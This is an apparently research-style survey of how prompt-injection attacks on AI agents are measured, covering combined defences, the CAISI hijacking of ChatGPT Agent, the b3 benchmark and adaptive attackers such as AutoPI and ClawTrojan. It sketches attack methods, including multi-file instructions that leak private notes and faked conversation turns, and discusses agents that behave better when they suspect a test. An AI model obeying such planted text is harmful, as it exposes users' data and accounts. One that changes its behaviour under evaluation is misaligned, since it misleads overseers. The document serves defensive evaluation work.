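The four-defence agent marks untrusted text, neutralises suspicious passages, checks proposed tool calls and removes anything that looks like a command. Its attack success rate was zero, but it completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks. Chen, Li and colleagues traced 30 of the 38 failures to interactions between the defences. For instance, cleaning a tool's output can remove evidence that a later check needs to approve a legitimate action. Markers added to the text can also corrupt a file's identifier, so the next tool can't find the file.

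When the attacker knew which defences the four-defence agent used and in what order, and wrote attacks for them, the agent's attack success rate (ASR) also rose from zero to 8.0%, the same as for the agent with only markers and restricted tools. This was higher than the share of ordinary tasks the four-defence agent completed.

Repairing the points where one defence passed text to the next raised completion of ordinary tasks from 5% to 35%, while the ASR of the fixed attacks stayed at zero. This supports the diagnosis, though at 35% the agent is still not very useful. A defence can also make an agent more susceptible to indirect prompt injection. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) reports this for several defences and attributes it to the distraction they introduced.

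Even a filter's error rate depends on what the rest of the system sends it. Yin and colleagues trained a small detector on examples of their seven attacks. When half of the test documents were hostile, about 3% of its alarms were false. With about nine clean documents for each hostile one, closer to the mix in their shopping assistant, about 29% were false. Even if the detector were just as good at telling hostile documents from clean ones, the change in the mix would raise the figure to about 21%, so the mix accounts for most of the increase. In an ordinary inbox, where hostile emails are much rarer, most of the alarms could be false, and the developer might have to make the filter less sensitive.

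### Safe parts that can do harm together

Suppose an agent has one tool that can read private files but not send data, and another that can send data but not read files. Neither tool can leak a file alone, but the agent can use both to read a file and send it to an attacker. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden capability separately may reach it together, if the capability requires a combination of things that neither agent has. Approving each component separately therefore cannot guarantee that the system is safe. The proof does not show how often dangerous combinations occur.

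In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) checked 1,520 skills from a public registry for ten risky combinations of capabilities. Skills can include scripts as well as instructions. Individually, 651 skills passed the check, but an automatic scan of the 211,575 pairs they form found a risky combination in 22% of the pairs.

After examining a sample of 200 cases, the researchers estimated that only about 18% of the risky combinations found by the scan were real. With a further assumption, that corresponds to about 4% of all pairs, or roughly 8,600. Checking skills one at a time would miss all of these, while a check of pairs based only on their listed capabilities would greatly exaggerate their number.

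Whether an agent uses a dangerous combination also depends on its model. In one set of direct requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 made a harmful tool call in all 39 trials. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a file but did not run it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control experiment, compliance was highest when no skills were installed. The skills determined what the agent could do, but whether it tried depended on how the model responded to the request. These requests came from the user, so the results don't show how the models would respond to the same requests in planted text.

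Connections between systems create similar gaps. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) examined mathematical models of eight pairings of protocols, the standards that agents use to communicate with tools and with each other. Of 43 security requirements for the combined systems, 30 had a counterexample, a possible sequence of events that violates the requirement. Much of the critical logic was in the software that joins two protocols, which neither protocol's security rules typically cover. Testers can use these counterexamples to decide where to look for attacks, although a counterexample in a model is not yet a working attack.

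### The ChatGPT Agent case

The clearest example in a commercial product comes from a test of ChatGPT Agent by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms the collaboration, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the testers found.

Early access to the agent helped CAISI's team understand its design before they attacked the released version. In July 2025 the team found two previously unknown software vulnerabilities. CAISI at first thought the product's other protections would stop any attacker from exploiting these vulnerabilities. It later found that an attacker could get around those protections by combining the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, CAISI's term for making an agent follow an attacker's instructions.

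The complete attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems available to the agent during the session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of receiving the report.

A conventional security reviewer could have recorded the software flaws as harmless because the product's other protections blocked access to them. Someone testing only prompt injection could have assumed that a hijacked agent could do only what its tools normally allow. Each would have relied on a barrier that the other half of the attack removed. Multiplying the separate success rates could not have revealed this, because the software flaws had no apparent success rate of their own.

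OpenAI has not published enough detail to show how often such combinations occur. The 50% figure applies to one attack on one version of the product, and CAISI's team had expertise in both cybersecurity and AI and knew more about the design than an ordinary outsider. The case still shows that an agent's resistance to planted text and the security of the software around it need testing together.

Working with OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute tested safeguards against biological misuse by users, not against planted text. OpenAI let the institute switch off some protections to examine parts of the system separately, and the institute also tested the product end to end. The end-to-end tests found configurations in which harmful content could enter or leave without triggering moderation. Testing the moderation model alone could not have found that flaw, because the test would have given the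 model the content that the product failed to send it.

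## Can one model call stand in for the whole agent?

In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) make the best case for testing the backbone model alone. They replace the complete agent with single model calls, each representing a moment when the attacker's text is in the context.

### What a threat snapshot contains

Bazinska and colleagues refer to each frozen model call as a threat snapshot. It describes the agent and the point it has reached in its work, and contains the full context the model would receive at that point. It also specifies where the attack goes in that context and how to score the model's output, from 0 to 1, by how close it comes to what the attacker wanted.

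In one snapshot, a travel planner has fetched several web pages and is about to write a seven-day plan for a trip to Armenia. The attack is in one of the pages, and the score measures how much of a phishing link appears in the plan. The tester doesn't run a search or load any pages, because their text is already in the context.

### The argument from statelessness

An agent's run alternates between the model and the scaffold:

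O_t = m(C_t)

C_{t+1} = f(O_t, C_t, t)

Here m is the backbone model, C_t is the context at call t, O_t is the model's output, and f is the scaffold. The model is stateless, so the only information it has from earlier calls is what the scaffold puts back into the context.

Planted text can therefore influence the model only through the context of some call. A multi-step attack is a chain of such calls, and a tester can write a snapshot for each one. To compare two models, the tester gives both the same snapshots and checks which model more often produces what the attacker wants. Bazinska and colleagues conclude that this comparison does not require a complete agent. Lakera's *The Backbone Breaker Benchmark* adds that simulations of full agents are too complex to reproduce or scale.

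### The b3 benchmark

Bazinska and colleagues used this method to build b3, short for backbone breaker benchmark. It covers ten applications, each at three levels of defence. The first level has few security instructions. The second has a more detailed system prompt and, where relevant, additional harmless data in the context. The third is the first level with the tested model also acting as a judge.

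The attacks came from an online game in which 947 people tried to break the ten applications. The game assigned each player one of seven models and showed a score after every attempt. Players produced 194,331 distinct attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. Bazinska and colleagues reran the successful ones on all seven models and kept the best 210, 21 for each application.

In four of the applications, the attacker types to the model directly. The other six involve indirect attacks.

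| Application | Where the attack is | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | Web page | A phishing link in the travel plan |
| Legal assistant | Public court filing | Witness details emailed to an outsider |
| Investment adviser | Company report that the user uploads | A positive recommendation |
| Code reviewer | Rule file from a public repository | Malicious code in a proposed fix |
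| Desktop chat | Description of a third-party tool | The user's chat history |
| Personal chatbot | Entry in the chatbot's memory | Replies only about Winnie-the-Pooh |

The first three most closely match the case of an attacker who controls only external data. Bazinska and colleagues also report separate scores for indirect attacks, which suit this threat better than the overall ranking does.

The evaluation covered 34 models from 2025 and earlier, some of them both with and without reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning had the best overall score. Reasoning made most models more secure, except for very small ones such as GPT-5 nano. Model size had no clear effect. Larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same family without reasoning, and only modestly better with it.

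### When the harmful action comes later

Each call does depend only on its context, apart from chance. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that models hosted by a provider can give different outputs for the same context even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness. Repeating the call accounts for this variation, and b3 runs every attack five times on each snapshot.

Choosing which call to test is harder. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked at AgentDojo runs in which Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, obeyed the planted text. The model made the harmful tool call in the same step that it read the text in only 29% of the banking runs and 66% of the team messaging runs, and made it later in the others. A test of the reading step alone that scored only tool calls would have missed most of the successful banking attacks.

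A later snapshot could catch them, but its context would have to include what the model did in between. Jia and colleagues instead replayed each run up to the reading step and let the agent continue to the end several times. They then calculated how much of the outcome was already settled at that step:

V = Var[p(s)] / ( ȳ(1 − ȳ) )

Here p(s) is the chance that the agent obeys the attacker when it continues from state s, and ȳ is the average of that chance over all states. V is 1 if the agent always obeys from some states and never from the others, and 0 if the chance is the same from every state. For Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 without reasoning and 0.62 with it. Without reasoning, then, the context at the reading step largely determined the outcome, even when the action came later. With reasoning, more than a third of the variation arose after the agent had received the text.

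A single-call test can also overstate the danger if it counts the first sign of compliance as a successful attack. *ANGLER* (2026) reports tests in which web agents engaged with malicious pop-ups in 52.4% of cases, but the attacker achieved their goal in only 17.1%. *AgentDrift* (2026) cites a similar gap in WASP, where attacks diverted agents in 17% to 86% of cases, but agents completed the attacker's full goal in at most 16%.

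The experiments by Jia and colleagues also qualify b3's finding about reasoning. Reasoning lowered the share of runs in which the attack succeeded from 42% to 32% for Qwen3-8B, but raised it from 62% to 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Bazinska and colleagues do not list Gemini 2.5 Flash among the models that reasoning made less secure. The two tests used different attacks and scoring, so testing single calls may not be the reason they disagree. Developers should still check how reasoning affects their own agent before relying on it as a defence.

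### Rebuilding the context from outside

A snapshot needs the agent's full context. The company running the agent can copy this from its own logs but usually hides it from outsiders. An outsider can write a plausible context, but it describes an invented agent.

The order of the context also affects how often an attack succeeds. In another experiment, Jia and colleagues kept the model and tasks the same but moved the tool descriptions from the system prompt to after the newest tool output. The share of runs in which Qwen3-8B followed the attacker's instructions fell from 48% to 29% in banking and from 68% to 54% in team messaging. An outsider who knew every word of the context but put it in the wrong order could therefore measure the wrong rate.

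A comparison of models could still be valid if such errors affected all models equally. Bazinska and colleagues strengthened the system prompt and found that the best and worst models stayed largely the same. They also wrote ten new snapshots and had a language model adapt the attacks to them. The new ranking of models had a correlation of 0.75 with the original one, where 1 means the same order. When they adapted the attacks back to the original snapshots, the correlation was 0.57, even though the scenarios were the same. So a ranking depends heavily on the quality of the attacks.

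These correlations are reportedly higher than those of about 97% and 90% of random rankings. The percentages are consistent with a comparison of only seven models, so this is a limited check on a ranking of 34. Another reason for caution is that, in the web-agent tests described earlier, the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly disappeared when the scaffold changed.

### Reaching the tested call

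A snapshot begins with the planted text already in the context. Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot show how likely an agent is to retrieve a hostile document in the first place. The success rate of a complete attack is

P(success) = Σ_s P(s) · p(s)

where P(s) is the chance that the agent first reads the text in state s, and p(s) is the chance that the attack then succeeds. Cases in which the agent never reads the text add nothing to the sum. A snapshot can help estimate p(s) for a state that the tester has chosen, but gives no information about P(s).

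Testing a single model call can rank two models in the wrong order, because the model also helps determine where the agent goes. Suppose an agent using model A reaches the planted text in 90% of runs and obeys it in 40% of those, while an agent using model B reaches it in 50% and obeys it in 60% of those. A test that starts from a snapshot with the planted text already in view would make A look safer, but attacks on the complete agent would succeed in 36% of runs with A and 30% with B.

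Liao and colleagues found something similar in their computer-use tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the worst possible result when runs began at the planted text. Over the whole task, however, attacks succeeded more often against Claude Opus 4.5, which was much better at reaching the text.

An attack's success also depends on when the agent reads the planted text. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), the odds of success fell about threefold for each extra turn before the text appeared, up to the third turn. Some of this drop may come from agents that finished their task before reaching the text. A snapshot would leave out those cases and could make late attacks look more dangerous than they are.

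### Adding up a chain

Bazinska and colleagues suggest using one snapshot for each step of a multi-step attack. In their example, a research agent reads the web and writes a report, and a trading agent buys shares based on it. One snapshot tests whether text on a web page can get a chosen string into the report. The other tests whether text in the report can make the trading agent buy.

Suppose that 60% of attack texts get into the report, and that 50% of the same texts would trigger a purchase if they were there. If the two steps are independent, the whole attack works for 60% × 50% = 30% of the texts. But if the texts that get into the report are also the persuasive ones, it could work for as many as 50%. If they are mostly the unpersuasive ones, it could work for as few as 10%. In general,

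max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both steps succeed) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

Bazinska and colleagues combine the scores by taking the minimum, here 50%. They call this a lower bound on the risk, because an attacker might also succeed by other routes. But for the route they tested, the minimum is the highest possible success rate. If the actual rate for that route is below 50%, the minimum is a lower bound on the total risk only if other routes make up the difference.

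A tester can multiply the rates if the second is measured on reports that the first step actually produced. That requires running the research agent, which the snapshots were partly meant to avoid. Bazinska and colleagues instead write the second context by hand and assume that the attacker can get any text into the report. A real research agent might summarise the text and leave out the instruction.

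Also, not all of the scores are success rates. For the legal assistant, the score averages two checks, one on the email's address and one on its contents. An email with the right contents and the wrong address scores 0.5, even though the attacker receives nothing.

### Flaws outside the model

Bazinska and colleagues leave out flaws in the surrounding software, such as badly managed permissions, to avoid confusing them with weaknesses of the model. This is reasonable for someone choosing a model, because a permission flaw in that software remains whichever model the agent uses.

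Because b3 tests single model calls and leaves out the rest of the agent, a good score is no evidence that the finished agent is safe. In the ChatGPT Agent case, the attack needed both a hijacked model and flaws in ordinary software. Leaving out the rest of the agent can also make it look less safe than it is. If the scaffold blocks emails to unknown addresses, an attack that makes the legal assistant write one does no harm, but b3 still counts it against the agent.

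### Comparing models

The method works best as a quick comparison of backbone models. A full b3 test scores 3,150 outputs per model, from 30 snapshots with 21 attacks each, and each attack is repeated five times. Each output takes one model call, plus another when the model acts as its own judge. The tester doesn't have to build websites, reset accounts or wait for long runs, and can repeat the test whenever a new model comes out.

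Inspect Evals' *b3* provides the benchmark's code, with options to run only certain attack types or defence levels. But Bazinska and colleagues withheld their best attacks from the public dataset to prevent misuse and make it harder for developers to train for the test. The average public attack scores 0.18, compared with 0.56 for the 210 attacks in the benchmark. Outsiders can follow the same procedure, but they can't reproduce the published scores, and a low score on the public attacks is only weak evidence of security.

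The method is more useful when developers make snapshots from their own agent's logs. These snapshots contain the real system prompt, tools and data, so developers can compare models in contexts the agent has actually reached. Developers still have to test the chosen model in the complete agent, because a different model may lead the agent into different contexts.

### Finding the step that failed

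Snapshots are also useful after an end-to-end test has found a successful attack. The tester can save the context at each step, rerun the steps separately and find where the attack first changed the agent's behavior.

Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, placed snapshots inside a complete research assistant made by NVIDIA. If a hostile document has no effect on the assistant's report, the search may have missed it or a later stage may have ignored it. They therefore inserted the hostile text directly into the search results and measured its effect after each of three writing stages. The effect mostly weakened from one stage to the next. They then instructed the final stage to leave out unrelated links and text, which roughly halved the average risk score in the retested scenarios, but at least one attack still worked in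 each.

In that assistant, the stages always run in the same order. But when an agent chooses its own steps, the harmful tool call may only carry out an earlier decision. Shah gives the example of a support agent that reads a planted instruction, decides to issue a refund and then issues it. Blocking that one refund would not remove its cause.

Shah's method keeps the run unchanged up to a chosen step, has the model make that step's decision again, and lets the agent continue to the end. It repeats this many times for each step. Redoing an early step also redoes everything after it, so even an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. The method therefore looks for the last step at which a new decision still changes how often the harm occurs. Shah has validated it only on artificial cases with a known cause, where it found the right step. Asking a language model to read the transcript and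 name the step instead is unreliable, with a best accuracy of about 14% on one benchmark.

Replaying a run requires the saved contexts and an environment where repeated tool calls do no damage. A developer or an outsider who runs an open-source agent on their own computer can arrange both, but an outsider who successfully attacks a closed commercial agent usually cannot.

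## What a measured success rate tells and what it hides

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with a system card, a developer's report on its own tests of a model. VentureBeat reported the card's figures for prompt injection. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model worked through a graphical interface and reasoned at length before acting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attack success rate (ASR) was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's added safeguards.

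All four rates describe the same model, so a reader who sees only one of them learns little. To make an ASR usable, the tester should report the user tasks, the attacker's goals and where the attacker's text was placed. The tester should also give the attempt budget and specify whether the rate is the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios broken within that budget. The report should include what the attacker knew, because knowing a defence's design can help an attacker get past it, as happened with MELON. It should also include the exact version of the model and scaffold, and every defence that was on, including any simulated user who could refuse an action.

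### Repeated attempts

If an attack has a 5% chance of working on each try and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 tries works is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 ≈ 64%

This calculation assumes that every scenario is equally easy to break. The scenarios were not equally easy in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by CAISI, a US government center. CAISI attacked AgentDojo agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now long out of date. It used five attacker goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%.

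That is a surprisingly small rise. If every attack had a 57% chance on each try, fewer than one in a billion would fail 25 times in a row, but about a fifth of the attacks never worked. Even an attack with an 11% chance per try would fail all 25 times only about once in 20, so most of that fifth probably had a very small chance or none. The remaining attacks must then have worked on about 70% of tries. So the failures clustered in certain scenarios, where trying again hardly helped.

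In general, if p_i is the chance per try in scenario i and p̄ is the average of these chances, the share of scenarios broken within k independent tries is

S_k = average of [1 − (1 − p_i)^k] ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)^k

An average success rate of 5% per try can mean that anywhere from 5% to 64% of scenarios break within 20 tries. The figure reaches 64% only if all scenarios are equally easy, and it stays at 5% if one scenario in 20 always breaks and the others never do. Testers therefore have to measure the rate at 20 tries, because they can't calculate it from the rate at one. The 64% limit applies only to repeats of the same attack, and an attacker who revises the text after each failure may do better.

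Whether the average rate or the rate after many attempts matters more depends on the attacker. Someone who sends one email to each of 1,000 similar users can expect about 50 hijacks at an average rate of 5%, however the failures cluster. The rate after many attempts is more relevant for an attacker who has a single target and can keep sending emails until one works.

CAISI also separated the results by attacker goal, because the average of 57% gave a harmless email the same weight as a ransom demand. Downloading and running a malicious script had a high success rate and could enable many other attacks. Mass theft of files succeeded much less often, but CAISI argues that developers should still take it seriously because a single success would do so much damage.

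### What zero successes prove

A tester who sees no successes at all may want to report that the agent is safe. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time is

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

An agent with no failures in 300 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 1%, so about ten of the next 1,000 hostile emails could hijack it.

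Clustering weakens the result further. Suppose the 300 runs are 30 scenarios repeated ten times each, and each scenario either always breaks or never does. The tester then has only 30 independent observations, and up to 9.5% of all such scenarios could be breakable.

An ASR of zero can also come from an agent that barely works. Tan, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control*, ran AgentDojo's attacks on two models with no defences and recorded an ASR of zero for both. The GPT-5.4 agent completed the user's task in 87.6% of the attacked runs, so it was able to act. The GLM-5.1 agent, which they tested only on team messaging, did so in only 7.6%, and limits on the provider's capacity disrupted some of its runs, so its ASR of zero is almost no evidence that it resists attacks.

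In their tests of AutoPI, Damianakis and Psounis check whether the agent can complete the attacker's goals at all by giving it each goal directly, as if the user had asked for it. The share of goals the agent completes at least once in 50 runs is a rough ceiling on the attack success rate (ASR). Most studies don't report this ceiling, so readers tend to assume it is 100%.

### Why fixed lists of attacks go stale

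The GPT-5.4 result covers 949 scenarios. Tan and colleagues call this an expanded subset of AgentDojo, but Damianakis and Psounis give the same number for all four environments of a recent version. With 949 independent runs, the formula above would put the limit at about 0.3%. But that limit applies only to the attacks tested, and AgentDojo's attacks have been public since 2024. Developers can train their models on public attacks, and newer models may recognise the style of these attacks even without such training.

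Tan and colleagues then built ClawTrojan, a set of attacks spread over several steps and files. In one example, a project note requires a short diagnostic block in release reports, and a later configuration file defines that block as text copied from the user's private notes. Each instruction looks harmless alone. Against GPT-5.4, the model with the perfect score on AgentDojo, these attacks had an ASR of 95.5%.

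The 95.5% success rate is also a poor estimate of everyday risk. Tan and colleagues tried each attack on GPT-5.4 while writing it and fixed those that failed, so a high rate was almost guaranteed. The experiment does show that GPT-5.4, which resisted AgentDojo's attacks, was still vulnerable to attacks written specifically for that model.

CAISI had found the same pattern with fairer testing. The strongest existing attack succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office environment and tested them on the rest. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments without being adapted to them.

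Defences that do well against old attacks often fail against attackers who adapt to them. Nasr and colleagues retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero in their original papers. Adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. For Meta-SecAlign, it rose from 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. The strongest of four injection detectors let 71% of attacks through.

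Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure where they could, so their success rates cannot be used to tell which defence is best. They conclude that a test can show that a defence is broken, but not that it would survive attacks no one has tried.

Automated search methods can also become less effective against newer models. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested the first version of AgentVigil against agents based on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Its success rate on AgentDojo never exceeded 0.3%, although it had done well against the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. This result partly answers a question that AgentVigil's original tests left open, which is how it performs when nearly all its starting templates fail.

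ASPIRE, a search system built mainly by Google researchers, reached a 52.4% success rate on one of the same agents. The two rates are not directly comparable, because AgentVigil had to use AgentDojo's user tasks and goals, while ASPIRE chose its own goals and wrote the user's request. A developer testing its own agent can write that request, but an outsider who controls only external data can't.

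### Counting kinds of attack

An attacker can break many scenarios with the same trick, and the attack success rate does not reveal this. Damianakis and Psounis therefore designed AutoPI to measure technique coverage, the share of known injection techniques that succeed at least once against a given agent.

They use their own catalogue, PIAtlas, which sorts attacks by how the text is constructed. Its six classes are divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. The classes cover attempts to override the user's task, false signs of where the text came from, disguised or encoded text, social pressure, role-play, and demands about the form of the answer.

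In each scenario, AutoPI first tries a fixed attack text from the benchmark. A language model then writes one short line for each of the 132 sub-techniques, fitted to the user's task and the surrounding document. If a line fails, another call to the same model reads the transcript and picks a likely reason from a fixed list, such as that the agent ignored the text as data. AutoPI uses this diagnosis to write up to three new versions of the line with the same sub-technique. The full search makes at most

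1 + 132 + 3 × 132 = 529

attempts per scenario, and stops at the first success.

The argument for coverage is that an attacker needs only one technique that works. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which an agent survives the best attacks of class c. A test that includes only some of the classes, S, instead of all of them, C, measures

min R_c over S ≥ min R_c over C

so it overstates the agent's robustness unless S happens to include the weakest class. Damianakis and Psounis illustrate this with figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October. Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts. When the attacker could use only turn injection, a technique that fakes the structure of the conversation, the model survived in 36%. The general attacker had evidently spent its attempts on other things. A test that left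 out turn injection would have missed the weakness too.

Developers train new models on the attacks that their testers find, so attacks that testers miss can also be missing from training. In a study that Damianakis and Psounis cite, researchers added automatically generated attacks to a model's training, but these attacks clustered around two templates. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

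Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with three other automated attackers on 97 AgentDojo scenarios. The target was Claude Haiku 5.5, a recent model that resists injection well. Climbing the Hill is an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning against increasingly resistant targets. AutoDojo's attacker could run on only 57 of the scenarios.

| Attacker | Most attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken | Classes with a success |
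|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's fixed text | 1 | 4 of 97 | 3 of 6 |
| PIMiner | 50 to 200 | 5 of 97 | 2 of 6 |
| Climbing the Hill | 100 | 5 of 97 | 4 of 6 |
| AutoDojo | 30 | 4 of 57 | 1 of 6 |
| AutoPI, full search | 529 | 6 of 97 | 5 of 6 |
| AutoPI, reworking the fixed text only | 601 | 6 of 97 | 3 of 6 |

The paper's abstract describes these results as a 20% to 50% higher ASR than rival attackers and 25% to 400% higher coverage of classes. In absolute terms, AutoPI broke one or two more scenarios than its rivals, with many more attempts, and chance could easily explain the difference. The coverage figures are also hard to interpret because one text can combine several techniques. AgentDojo's fixed text, for example, counts for three classes by itself.

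AutoPI's full search ran the agent about 44,500 times, using attacks of every class and knowledge of the user's task, and succeeded in only 6% of the scenarios. This is much better evidence that the model resists attacks than a 0% success rate from one fixed attack text. The result still depends on the attacker model, the fairly small Qwen3.6-35B, and a stronger one might succeed in more scenarios.

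Against a weaker target, the agent based on Qwen3.6-35B, the attacker with the higher ASR had lower coverage. With equal compute, Climbing the Hill broke 84.1% of AgentDojo's scenarios, compared with 42.9% for AutoPI's full search. But in a longer test, AutoPI's successes included 31 of the 34 techniques, while Climbing the Hill's included only 21. More than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successes contained a claim of authority, so a model trained on them might learn to resist little else.

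AutoPI writes its attacks from the same catalogue used to measure coverage, which may give it an advantage on that measure. Damianakis and Psounis tried to prevent this by having another model label every successful text without knowing which attacker wrote it. AutoPI also led when they compared equal numbers of successes, though by less, with an average of 22.9 techniques against 20.4 for PIMiner. On the scenarios from the public competition, where each attacker had at most 13 labelled successes, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill showed more techniques than AutoPI.

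He and colleagues measure coverage differently. They count a distinct vulnerability for each combination of harmful result, injection method and location for the injected text that has worked at least once. One component of ASPIRE explores new combinations and another exploits promising ones. They tested these components separately and together on AgentDojo, and also ran the complete system against three defences. The table gives the results; its last three vulnerability counts are calculated from percentages in the AutoPI paper.

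| Search and defence | ASR, share of tests | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting only, no defence | 45.5% | 24 |
| Exploring only, no defence | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both, no defence | 52.4% | 96 |
| Both, markers around data (Spotlighting) | 45.9% | 89 |
| Both, MELON | 51.0% | 78 |
| Both, injection filter (PI-Guard) | 42.0% | 84 |

The exploiting search had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than the exploring one but found less than a third as many vulnerabilities. The choice of measure also changes which defence looks best. PI-Guard lowered the ASR most, but MELON, which hardly changed it, removed the most vulnerabilities.

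ASPIRE chooses which tests to run, so its attack success rate partly reflects how often it returns to something that already worked. The number of distinct vulnerabilities depends on how finely the researchers divide methods and results into categories. Counts from two searches can be compared if both use the same categories, but ASPIRE's 96 and AutoPI's 31 are based on different ones.

### Figures from the developers

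Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish results for prompt injection, and the table shows some of their figures from 2026. The figures for Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are from the Fable 5 system card, published in June, as reported by Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency. The Gemini figure is 100% minus the 60% survival rate, and the last row is OpenAI's result with GPT-Red.

| Model | Test | Attempts | ASR |
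|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tool use, adaptive attacks | 150 per scenario | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 | Competition scenarios, no added safeguards | Practice queries, then a final attack | Under 4% on average |

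The measured attack success rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash is about 100 times that for Claude Fable 5, but the two rates aren't comparable because one company tested coding and the other tested tool use, with different attackers. The setting alone can change the rate substantially, as the two results for Opus 4.6 show. OpenAI's figure comes from an attacker that had been used to train the target.

Even figures from one company can mislead. Attacks succeed more often against Opus 4.8 in coding than against the older Opus 4.6. The newer model may be weaker, or Anthropic may have made the attacks stronger, and the two percentages alone aren't enough to tell which. The meaning of a rate also depends on what is counted. If 0.41% is a share of scenarios, the attacker broke fewer than one in 200. If it is a share of individual attempts, the attacker could have broken up to 56% of the scenarios at least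 once, given 200 independent tries at each.

The success rate also depends on how the attack arrives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate when attacks came directly through chat and a higher one when they came through tools and external content. Anyone interested in planted text should therefore ignore any overall rate that combines the two.

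According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all use scenarios from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic calls Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect injection. But Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of attacks from the competition, which can become outdated, while OpenAI let GPT-Red search for new ones. A fair ranking would need the same scenarios and budget for every model, and new attacks developed separately against each.

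Such a ranking would also need regular updates. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November, five months after Fable 5 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and the 0.41% for Fable 5 does not apply to the new model.

### When the judge is wrong

Many tests rely on a language model to decide whether an attack succeeded. If it recognises a share s of the real successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures, the measured rate is

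q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

where p is the true rate. Take a judge with s = 90% and f = 1%. If the true rate is 50%, it reports 45.5%, which is close enough for most purposes. If the true rate is 0.5%, it reports about 1.4%, and roughly seven in ten of the reported successes are mistakes. The same judge is thus far less reliable for the most resistant agents. In OpenAI's replay of human attacks on GPT-5.6, the only success the grader counted was an error.

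A tester who has hand-checked a sample of the judge's decisions can estimate s and f and solve for p:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

This correction fails if the attacker uses the judge's verdicts to choose its next text. The search then favours both texts that hijack the agent and texts that deceive the judge, so f rises as the search goes on. Nasr et al. warn that model judges can be exploited this way, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand. He et al. use a language model to interpret unclear runs, but count a vulnerability only if fixed rules also confirm the harmful result.

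Safety filters can also block calls to a judge model. When Damianakis and Psounis used Claude Opus 5.5 to label successful attacks by technique, the provider's filter stopped about 5% of the calls, so they had to leave out 123 of 3,171 successfully attacked scenarios. Of these, 62 were PIMiner's successes against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, about 10% of its total there, so the filter may have made PIMiner's attacks look less varied than they were.

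### When the agent suspects a test

An agent may behave differently if it suspects that someone is testing it. If it suspects a test in a share a of the runs, the measured rate is

ASR = a·r_test + (1 − a)·r_real

where r_test is the rate when it suspects a test and r_real the rate when it does not. Suppose the agent suspects a test in 60% of runs and then never obeys the planted text, but obeys it 5% of the time otherwise. The tester measures 2%, while users who never arouse its suspicion face 5%. The error can also go the other way, if the agent makes a harmful payment because it has concluded that the money isn't real.

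OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses a related behaviour, metagaming, in which the model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. A note added in September warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider such a result together with the findings on evaluation awareness. The note is about OpenAI's alignment tests, but the same caution applies to tests in which planted text causes no observed failures.

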